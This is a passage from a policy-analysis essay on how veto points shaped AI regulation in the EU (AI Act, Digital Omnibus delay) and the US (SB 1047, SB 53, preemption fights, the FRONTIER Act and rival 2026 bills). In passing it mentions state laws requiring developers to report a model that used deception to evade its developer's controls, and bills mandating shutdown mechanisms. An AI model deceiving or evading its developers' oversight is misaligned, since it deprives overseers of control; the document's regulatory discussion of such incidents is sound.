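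The people who choose a default may also expect to have less power later. Ostrom cites work by Matthias Messner and Mattias Polborn on why voters sometimes use a simple majority to require a two-thirds majority for future bond issues. Those voters expect the population and its preferences to change, and want to make it harder for a later majority to spend money against their wishes. If the constitution allowed it, a temporary majority for AI licensing could likewise require a larger majority to repeal the law than was needed to pass it. A temporary majority against licensing could use the same method to make a licensing law harder to pass.

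## The joint-decision trap and European Union AI law

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026 unless the EU passed another law to postpone them. The people who wanted less restriction therefore needed many others to agree. They got that agreement in about eight months, and a postponement came into force on July 27. This fits poorly with the idea that vetoes protect whatever is already in place, and with Fritz Scharpf's joint-decision trap, the best-known theory of why European governments struggle to change their common policies.

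### How governments get stuck

Scharpf identified the trap in West Germany and then applied the idea to the European Community, which later became the EU. The trap requires two conditions: central decisions depend directly on the agreement of member governments, and that agreement has to be unanimous or nearly so. The first condition matters because governments have interests of their own. A US senator represents a state's voters, but a German state government votes in the federal upper chamber itself, where it also protects its own budget and powers.

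One of his examples is aid to poor regions, which the federal and state governments ran jointly. After the recession of 1974, unemployment in some old industrial areas became much worse than in many of the rural areas that received aid. The states could not agree to move the money, so the federal government paid for extra programs. Regions then competed again to subsidize the same companies, which the original program was supposed to stop.

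A joint-decision system is a trap if its results tend to be worse than a unitary government of similar size and resources could achieve, and if it is still a "local optimum" for all the participants who might have the power to change it. No small reform looks better to them than the current system, and a large one would leave many of them worse off at first. In the 1970s the West German federal government needed the states' help against unemployment and inflation, so it kept buying their cooperation rather than fight over the constitution. The federal share of total public revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983.

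When governments already make policy jointly, a failure to agree keeps the existing policy in force, unlike a failure in talks on a first agreement. Members may also be unable to act alone. The AI Act bars member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless it explicitly allows them, so if the EU cannot agree to tighten a rule, a worried government has few legal ways to tighten it at home.

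### Confrontation, bargaining and problem solving

Unanimity does not have to produce bad policy, in Scharpf's view. A lot depends on how the participants deal with each other.

Governments may try confrontation, in which the stronger side uses its power to impose what it wants. This is nearly useless to reformers who need everyone's consent, but it suits a government that likes the status quo and only has to keep refusing. Confrontation can work for a government seeking change if it can credibly threaten to leave, as Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher did to win significant policy changes. The same threat would not have been credible from a country that obviously needed the common market.

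In bargaining, each government pursues its own interests and accepts a deal that leaves it no worse off than no deal. Bargaining works when the winners can compensate the losers, but works badly when the loss can't be valued in money, as with national sovereignty, or when a proposal's drawbacks are certain and its benefits vague.

In problem solving, participants judge the options by a common goal and decide what to do separately from who bears the burden. They may then accept sacrifices without immediate compensation. Scharpf thinks this produces better policy but is hard to keep up, because an honest disagreement about the goal can look like betrayal. A shared sense of vulnerability helps sustain it, as it has in some of the smaller European states. He blames the failures in Germany and Europe on unanimity combined with bargaining.

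A danger from AI that threatened every country could in principle encourage problem solving, but only if they all believed the danger was real.

### Ways out of the trap

The EU has moved most of its lawmaking from unanimity to qualified majority voting. A law proposed by the Commission, the EU's executive, now usually needs the support of 55% of the member states (15 of 27) in the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote. Those states must together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents with more than 35% of the population can block the law if they include at least four states. An abstention counts as a vote against. The directly elected European Parliament must also approve the law.

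In 1988 Scharpf expected majority voting to make little difference, because governments would want to keep their vetoes. German states had avoided outvoting each other even where the law allowed it. The hundreds of laws that followed the Single European Act suggest he was too pessimistic. *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (2006) narrowed his claim to decisions that need the agreement of the Commission, the governments and Parliament, excluding those that the Court of Justice, the European Central Bank or the Commission can make alone.

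Ten years later, Scharpf (2016), in *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule*, still saw a trap in ordinary EU lawmaking, since the Council generally looks for consensus even when a qualified majority would be enough. But he accepted that supporters of a law often get more than the lowest common denominator. One way they do so is through package deals, in which a government gives way on one subject in return for a gain on another. Heads of government are particularly good at making these deals because they can trade across subjects and make concessions that their ministers could not.

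Supporters can also look for a legal basis with an easier voting rule. Martinsen and Falkner (2011), in *Social Policy*, describe how the Single European Act allowed majority voting on workers' health and safety. Thatcher thought the provision too technical to matter, but the other governments later used it to limit working hours. Another method is to move the negotiations to a different forum. From 1992 the Commission could hand social policy questions to employers and unions, and the Council could turn their agreements into law. In almost twenty years this produced only three binding cross-industry agreements, on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts.

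Courts can bypass governments. In 1998 the Court of Justice ruled that health care counts as a service under EU market rules. The governments had meant to keep health care national, but they never managed to amend the treaty to reverse the ruling. Martinsen and Falkner call this a "court-decision trap", because vetoes made it hard to overturn a judgment as well as to pass a law. The Commission can also gain power from deadlock, as it has with genetically modified crops.

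A majority can pass a law and still not get what it wants, because the EU depends on member states to carry out its laws. In 2015 the Council voted by majority to set quotas for relocating 120,000 refugees. Governments in Central and Eastern Europe disputed the decision, and Scharpf reported a year later that hardly any of the refugees had been relocated.

The AI Act rests on the treaty article about the internal market, so it needed only a qualified majority. According to Scharpf, common product standards pass fairly easily under that article because governments and companies both want access to the wider market. Rules about how companies produce things have been much harder to pass. The AI Act mostly covers what companies sell and how people use it, and it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A European limit on training runs would be closer to a rule about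 production, so it would probably be harder to pass than the AI Act was.

### What survived the objections of 2023

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the part of the law that matters most for frontier AI, nearly failed. In June 2023, Parliament had voted to require developers of all such models to assess and reduce risks before release. In November, when negotiations were almost finished, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising young AI company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that might have had to comply with Parliament's requirements.

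The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, well above the 35% needed to block a law. But a blocking minority must include at least four governments, so they needed one more, and even Malta would have been enough. They were therefore close to having a veto, and the other governments had good reason to look for a compromise.

Negotiators reached an agreement in December after three days of talks. The duties stayed binding, but Parliament gave up on applying the strict ones to every model. All developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Most must also keep technical documentation, though many open-source models are exempt. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The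 three governments also got a role for codes of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

The AI Act goes further than the lowest common denominator, which would have been voluntary codes. But it still regulates how risks are managed, and does not require anyone to get permission before training a model.

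The compromise also deals with drift better than a fixed number would. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, and its change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. An objection needs a qualified majority in the Council or a majority of all members of Parliament. A few governments therefore cannot keep an outdated threshold just by refusing to agree to a new one, although it will stay in place if the Commission never acts.

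### The liability proposal that the Commission withdrew

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, fared worse. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI output that did the damage, unless the company proved otherwise.

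In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Liability therefore remained mostly a matter of national law, and nobody had to vote for that. A revised EU law on defective products, which member states have until December 9, 2026 to apply, covers software and gives victims some protection, but it doesn't replace the rules on proving fault that were the directive's main purpose.

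This fits the simple theory of vetoes fairly well, but it fits Scharpf's trap less well because there was no common policy to get stuck with. It also shows how much depends on the Commission, which alone can normally propose EU laws and can also withdraw its proposals. Members of Parliament who still wanted the directive could not introduce it themselves.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The law that postponed the high-risk duties is the best test of the trap, because the trap predicts that an existing common policy will survive even after it stops working well. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025. In March 2026 Parliament adopted its own version by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence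 Act*. Parliament wanted fixed starting dates, whereas the Commission had linked the dates to progress on technical standards. It also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

Both sides accepted a delay, but some governments and members of Parliament also wanted to exempt industries that already had their own safety rules. Talks on April 28 failed over this exemption after about 12 hours, according to a Reuters report summarized by longform.social (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* also attributed the hold-up to the list of regulated products, and noted the pressure to finish before August.

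Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, nine days after the failed talks. The member states' ambassadors approved it on May 13, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament passed it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted it on June 29, at a meeting of employment and health ministers, as the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) shows. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days before the old deadline.

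| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and biometric identification | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
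| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

For some systems the delay will be permanent. The high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date unless its design changes significantly. One unit sold in time is enough to cover later units of the same model. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 can therefore go on selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it leaves the design alone. (Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

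The industry dispute ended in a typical package deal. Of the twelve groups of product rules at issue, only machinery left the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For the other eleven, the Commission can remove duties that overlap with rules giving the same protection. Parliament got its ban on nudifier apps, which in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* Michael McNamara, one of its lead negotiators, called a key part of Parliament's mandate. The European Union also expanded its central AI Office's power to supervise systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, which moved some authority away from the 27 member states.

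That last change is an exception to Scharpf's expectation that governments will compromise on policy but not on their own control, though a small one, because the governments kept their votes in the Council.

### Why the delay passed

The EU's official explanation, given in the preamble, is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities to supervise high-risk systems. Companies would have had legal duties with no agreed way to show that they met them, so even someone who strongly supported the duties could have preferred to wait.

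Suppose that, on the strictness scale from 0 to 10, the law is at 2 but will move to 7 on August 2 if nobody acts, and that the players who must agree prefer 3, 5 and 6. They could all accept a permanent compromise between 5 and 7. But the player at 6 should refuse a plain delay, which would keep the law at 2, because 7 is much closer to its ideal. A player at 8 would refuse any softening. So if players like these agreed to a delay, either the duties had become less attractive than their strictness alone would suggest, or the supporters of strict rules got something in return. Both seem to have happened in the Omnibus.

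The deadline also helped. In 2026, failure to agree would have brought in duties that most participants thought premature. The side that wanted more exemptions for industry could not hold out for long, since its own companies would have faced those duties first. Scharpf describes similar pressure over the Community's budget in 1984, when governments managed even limited reforms only because Britain might leave and the money for farm subsidies was running out.

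Support in Parliament weakened. The final text got 146 fewer votes than Parliament's own version, and abstentions rose from 23 to 174. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to back the compromise and that French centrists and socialists mostly abstained. But there were far too few opponents to block the text and let the old deadline take effect.

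A restrictive default that needs preparation is therefore weaker than it looks. The August deadline depended on standards bodies, 27 governments and the organizations that certify products all doing their work on time. None of them had a formal veto over the AI Act, but their delays made it hard to apply. Member governments were responsible for part of the delay and then voted on whether to postpone the duties. A flat ban needs much less preparation, and the one on nudifier apps took effect on December 2, 2026, less than five months after the law was signed.

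### Competition and lobbying

Late technical standards explain only part of the Omnibus, which also relaxed a duty that did not depend on them. The AI Act had required companies to make sure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the new text, companies only have to support their staff's learning, not ensure any particular level of knowledge. The European Union gave the burden on smaller companies as a reason, so the wish to cut costs clearly mattered on its own.

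Companies asked for a delay well before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August. By November, however, it had proposed delaying the high-risk duties. In the meantime, the standards had fallen further behind schedule, the Trump administration had continued to attack European technology rules, and European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China. The Council presented the final law as a step toward "a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

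It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. If lobbying by the largest AI developers had been decisive, one might have expected the duties for general-purpose models, which affect them most, to be delayed, but they were not. The high-risk duties fall on a much wider range of European businesses, including manufacturers and employers, and many more governments had companies to protect. This suggests that domestic economic interests mattered as well as the race with America and China, although the two are hard to separate when the argument for helping European companies is that they have to compete.

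On the whole, EU AI policy does not fit the joint-decision trap very well. The liability proposal failed as new laws ordinarily do when too many people object. The general-purpose rules passed despite opposition from three of the largest governments, and the high-risk timetable changed within months once most participants wanted it to. Ganghof's point about tax reform, that the number of vetoes matters less when the players' views move together, applies here. This time they moved against restriction, but the same governments and Parliament added a new ban in the same law, so the procedure itself did not favor one direction.

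The Commission had the most influence over timing. In July 2025, its refusal to propose a delay was enough to keep the timetable unchanged, whatever the companies or individual governments wanted. Another postponement would again need a Commission proposal and majorities in both Parliament and the Council. Without another postponement, the duties for high-risk uses start on December 2, 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

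## American veto points, from SB 1047 to the preemption fights

Any member of Congress can introduce an AI bill, whereas in the European Union the Commission normally has to propose one. But an American bill then has to get past a long series of veto points, stages at which someone can stop it.

| Stage | Federal bill | California bill |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | A House or Senate chair can decline to hold a vote | A chair in either chamber can do the same |
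| Floor schedule | The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader decide what comes up | The leaders of the two chambers decide |
| Floor vote | A majority of the House, but usually 60 of 100 senators to end debate (the filibuster) | A majority of each chamber |
| Other chamber | Both must pass the same text | Both must pass the same text |
| Executive | The president can veto, and two-thirds of both chambers can override | The governor can veto, with the same rule |
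| Courts | Judges can strike it down | Judges can strike it down, including for conflict with federal law |

Some of these obstacles are weaker than they look. For example, a majority of House members can force a vote that the Speaker does not want by signing a petition. Time is a stronger obstacle, because bills lapse if they have not become law when a two-year Congress ends, and the current one ends on January 3, 2027.

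Veto points can also outnumber veto players. Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2025 and 2026, so Tsebelis's method counts them as a single player at most of these stages. The filibuster added a second player, because Republicans began that Congress with 53 senators and most bills needed at least seven votes from outside the party.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would also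 have had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a developer broke the rules and harm followed, the state attorney general could have sued.

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it over the summer. To get it through the Assembly's appropriations committee, Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and much of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The Assembly then passed it by about three to one.

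Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. It would have put strict rules on simple uses of large models and none on dangerous uses of small ones, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom was right that a fixed compute threshold misses small models as techniques improve, although the bill would have let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027. But his veto left both large and small models without rules, so his worry about the burden on developers probably mattered more to his decision. An override needed two-thirds of each chamber, but the bill had passed the Assembly with less than that, and California's legislators had not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

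Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the clearest American case of one actor blocking a restriction on frontier AI that every other required actor had approved. Newsom and nearly all the legislators who voted for the bill were Democrats, so counting only parties would have missed him as a separate veto player.

### What two governors would accept

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the attorney general's power to sue over harm a model does. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish their safety plans and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident.

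Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a similar shift from liability toward transparency across the states and attributed part of it to the controversy over SB 1047. Its other main examples were a Michigan bill and New York's RAISE Act.

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with more than two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Their version was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it in the next session. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

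The legislators had enough votes on paper to override Hochul, but they took her offer. Some might not have voted against a governor of their own party, and taking the offer avoided a fight. In both states, the final law was about as strict as the governor would accept, as the simple model predicts when the governor is the least willing veto player.

Illinois has since passed its own law. All three states' laws rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of them stops a developer from training a larger model.

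Stricter rules remained possible after the governors' vetoes. In September 2026, Newsom signed bills to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These bills restored part of SB 1047's system of outside checks in a milder form. Newsom vetoed other AI bills the same month, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers with AI.

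### Three attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws wanted Congress to override those laws, which is called preemption. Because preemption would remove limits on AI, the effort to pass it tests whether American veto points hinder only restraint or any change.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass it without Democrats. But under the Byrd rule, senators can have a provision removed if its effect on the budget is only incidental. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes.

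That solved the procedural problem, but Republicans still disagreed about the moratorium. Some of the party's hardliners joined Democrats in opposing it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, offered her a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for laws like Tennessee's. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collected objections from groups that said the compromise's vague wording would let technology companies challenge almost any state law in court.

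Blackburn backed out during the voting session, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025.

Blackburn later called this an "overwhelming bipartisan majority" in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. But the count overstates the opposition. Brodkin (2025) notes in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* that Cruz voted to remove his own plan once he had lost. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz thought the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. The real margin was probably narrow. The moratorium was already in the bill, so opponents needed a majority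 to remove it, which 47 Democrats and four Republicans would have given them.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. This time the filibuster applied. Negotiators left preemption out of the final text, although Trump had asked for it, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported. They also left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before exporting advanced chips. *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) mentions both omissions. Congress therefore failed in the same negotiations both to remove state limits on AI and to add a federal limit on chip exports.

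Trump next turned to an executive order, which needed nobody's consent. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and other agencies to look for ways to withhold broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. But a president cannot cancel a state law. A court has to find that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and without a federal AI statute there was little for state laws to conflict with. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. That law dealt with uses such as hiring, so a ruling against it would not have settled whether a state may regulate frontier developers.

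The administration still needed Congress, and in March 2026 it asked for a law to preempt state AI rules that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects national security. It was willing to let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

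### Preemption in exchange for a federal standard

In the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal rules for frontier developers in return for a three-year block on state regulation of AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft included audits of the leading developers twice a year. The block could have displaced several state laws on developers, including three on frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

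The federal rules were stricter in some ways than the state laws they would have replaced, and weaker in others. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that developers would have had to report some incidents even if nobody had been harmed. But they would not have had to report a model that used deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws require them to do.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought preemption made it "net-negative as written". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he said Congress should fix the draft and pass it.

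Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill's requirements depended on a developer's size and included risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

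The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets a fairly loose standard for safety. A developer has done enough about catastrophic risk when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, so a very useful model could pass while still being quite dangerous.

The bill's preemption was narrower than the draft's. According to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. In November Trahan published a revised version that made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte did not sign on to it, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

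Suppose a federal safety standard is worth 3 points to Democrats and −1 to Republicans, while overriding all state AI laws is worth −4 to Democrats and 2 to Republicans. If both parties must consent, neither measure can pass alone. If a bill combines the standard with a share p of the preemption, Democrats gain 3 − 4p, which is positive when p is below three-quarters. Republicans gain 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one-half. The bill can therefore pass only if p is between one-half and three-quarters.

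On these numbers, the June draft is near p = 1 and loses the Democrats, while the November revision is at p = 0 and loses the Republicans. The July bill, with its mixed sponsors, might fall in the range that suits both. The numbers are invented to match what happened, which is the habit Ganghof warned about. But they explain why people who all want a federal standard can fail to pass one, and why a concession to one party can lose the other's support.

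### September 2026 in Congress

The July bill never got a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. One of the 11 dealt with transparency, incident reports and outside audits for developers of advanced AI. The House had time for AI-related legislation, since it approved a bill on data centers' energy costs that same week.

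House Speaker Mike Johnson controls that schedule. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). After a White House meeting with AI executives on September 29, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any bill, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported.

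Senators can also let a popular bill wait after a committee approves it. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, an age-verification bill, in spring 2026, but as of May no floor vote had been scheduled (PYMNTS, *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act*, 2026).

In September, several senators tried to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip debate. The procedure fails if any senator objects, as Belmore (2026) notes in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

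On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent for a bill that would make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the bill by objecting. Bolt (2026) reported the objection with approval in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would have set enforceable technical standards, and developers would have had to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. The next day he also blocked a bill by Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

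A single senator's objection only stops an AI bill from passing by unanimous consent. The majority leader, John Thune, could still have brought up any of these bills in the ordinary way, which takes days of floor time and usually 60 votes. So the objections mattered because Senate leaders had not made time for the bills. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other business Congress had not finished, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

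Cruz was open to some federal rules and was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he insisted that any federal standard also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from that month included a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws.

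On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. By September 29, both Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections.

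### Three bills and a new majority

Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
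|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |
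| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The MONITOR Act would change the default by requiring a license to release a model. (The White House has already been approving some releases without a statute.) Under the SAFE AI Act, a model that meets the standards can be released unless the regulator uses its power to block it.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. It would let the regulator limit how fast companies increase capabilities, or what inputs they use to build new models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

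Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the bill would take 18 months to start. At the lowest of the rates that Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold in that time. (Warner has a separate bill called the SAFE AI Act, which deals with sexual abuse images.)

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But the bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act.

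The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Their leaders will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to the floor, so Cruz and Johnson will lose control of the schedule. A preemption law without strong federal rules will need the consent of Democrats, who have mostly opposed such a law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect state laws to keep differing but think a federal standard is possible.

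The filibuster and the president's veto remain after the elections. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate on most bills, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. In the earlier model's terms, a different player will make the proposals, but the winset still depends on what the Republicans and Trump will accept. If they reject any bill without preemption, and Democrats reject any bill with it, the new majority can hold votes on AI bills but cannot enact them.

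The outgoing Congress could still act before it leaves. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks after the election to push through a bill of their choice (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). No such bill had become law by December 5. If Congress doesn't pass the three proposals before they lapse in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

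### What the vetoes protected

Congress twice refused to remove state limits on AI in 2025, and in 2026 it passed none of the main bills to limit frontier AI. Many of the same obstacles hindered both efforts. The filibuster made it harder to include preemption in the defense bill and to pass a federal safety law, while disagreement among Republicans sank the moratorium and several of September's bills. This counts against any claim that American veto points inherently favor AI development.

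The vetoes blocked both sides but still helped development more, as premise 2 implies. States kept laws that mainly require developers to publish and report because preemption failed, while the failure of the federal bills left developers free to train and release more capable models.

The failure of preemption also left room for stricter state laws. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California unveiled proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. If the ten-year moratorium had passed, the state would have had to give up broadband money or wait until 2035 to adopt them. Dispersed authority helped restraint here, because states that wanted rules could act without the agreement of the others.

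### Were the vetoes really what mattered?

A skeptic could say that the number of vetoes explains very little of this, and that politicians simply did what they and their donors wanted. Comparing states supports this view. Nearly every state has two legislative chambers and a governor with a veto, yet AEI's comparison of enacted frontier laws covered only three states, all with Democratic governors and legislatures. In California, the same governor vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed one in 2025 under the same procedure, after changes to the bill and to some opinions about it.

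Similarly, in the budget fight, the moratorium's supporters avoided one veto point, the filibuster, but still lost because too few Republicans firmly supported the plan.

The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. Its backers did not get preemption. By the third quarter of 2026 the fund reported no new donations, and funds that favor AI safety had become major spenders, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

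In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI changed their public position and called for slower development. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for regulation. Congress still passed nothing. If the industry's wishes had been decisive, Congress should have been able to pass at least a mild law.

But a company that asks for regulation may not want a strong law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably worse than no law, because it could make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. He also feared that it would prevent a stronger law later. Companies may therefore have been lobbying for different things, and their public statements are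 weak evidence of what they wanted Congress to pass.

SB 1047 is the best evidence that veto points matter. Both chambers passed it by large margins, and it would have become law if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it. His preferences decided the outcome only because the bill needed his consent. The legislators' preferences alone would have produced a much stricter law than SB 53.

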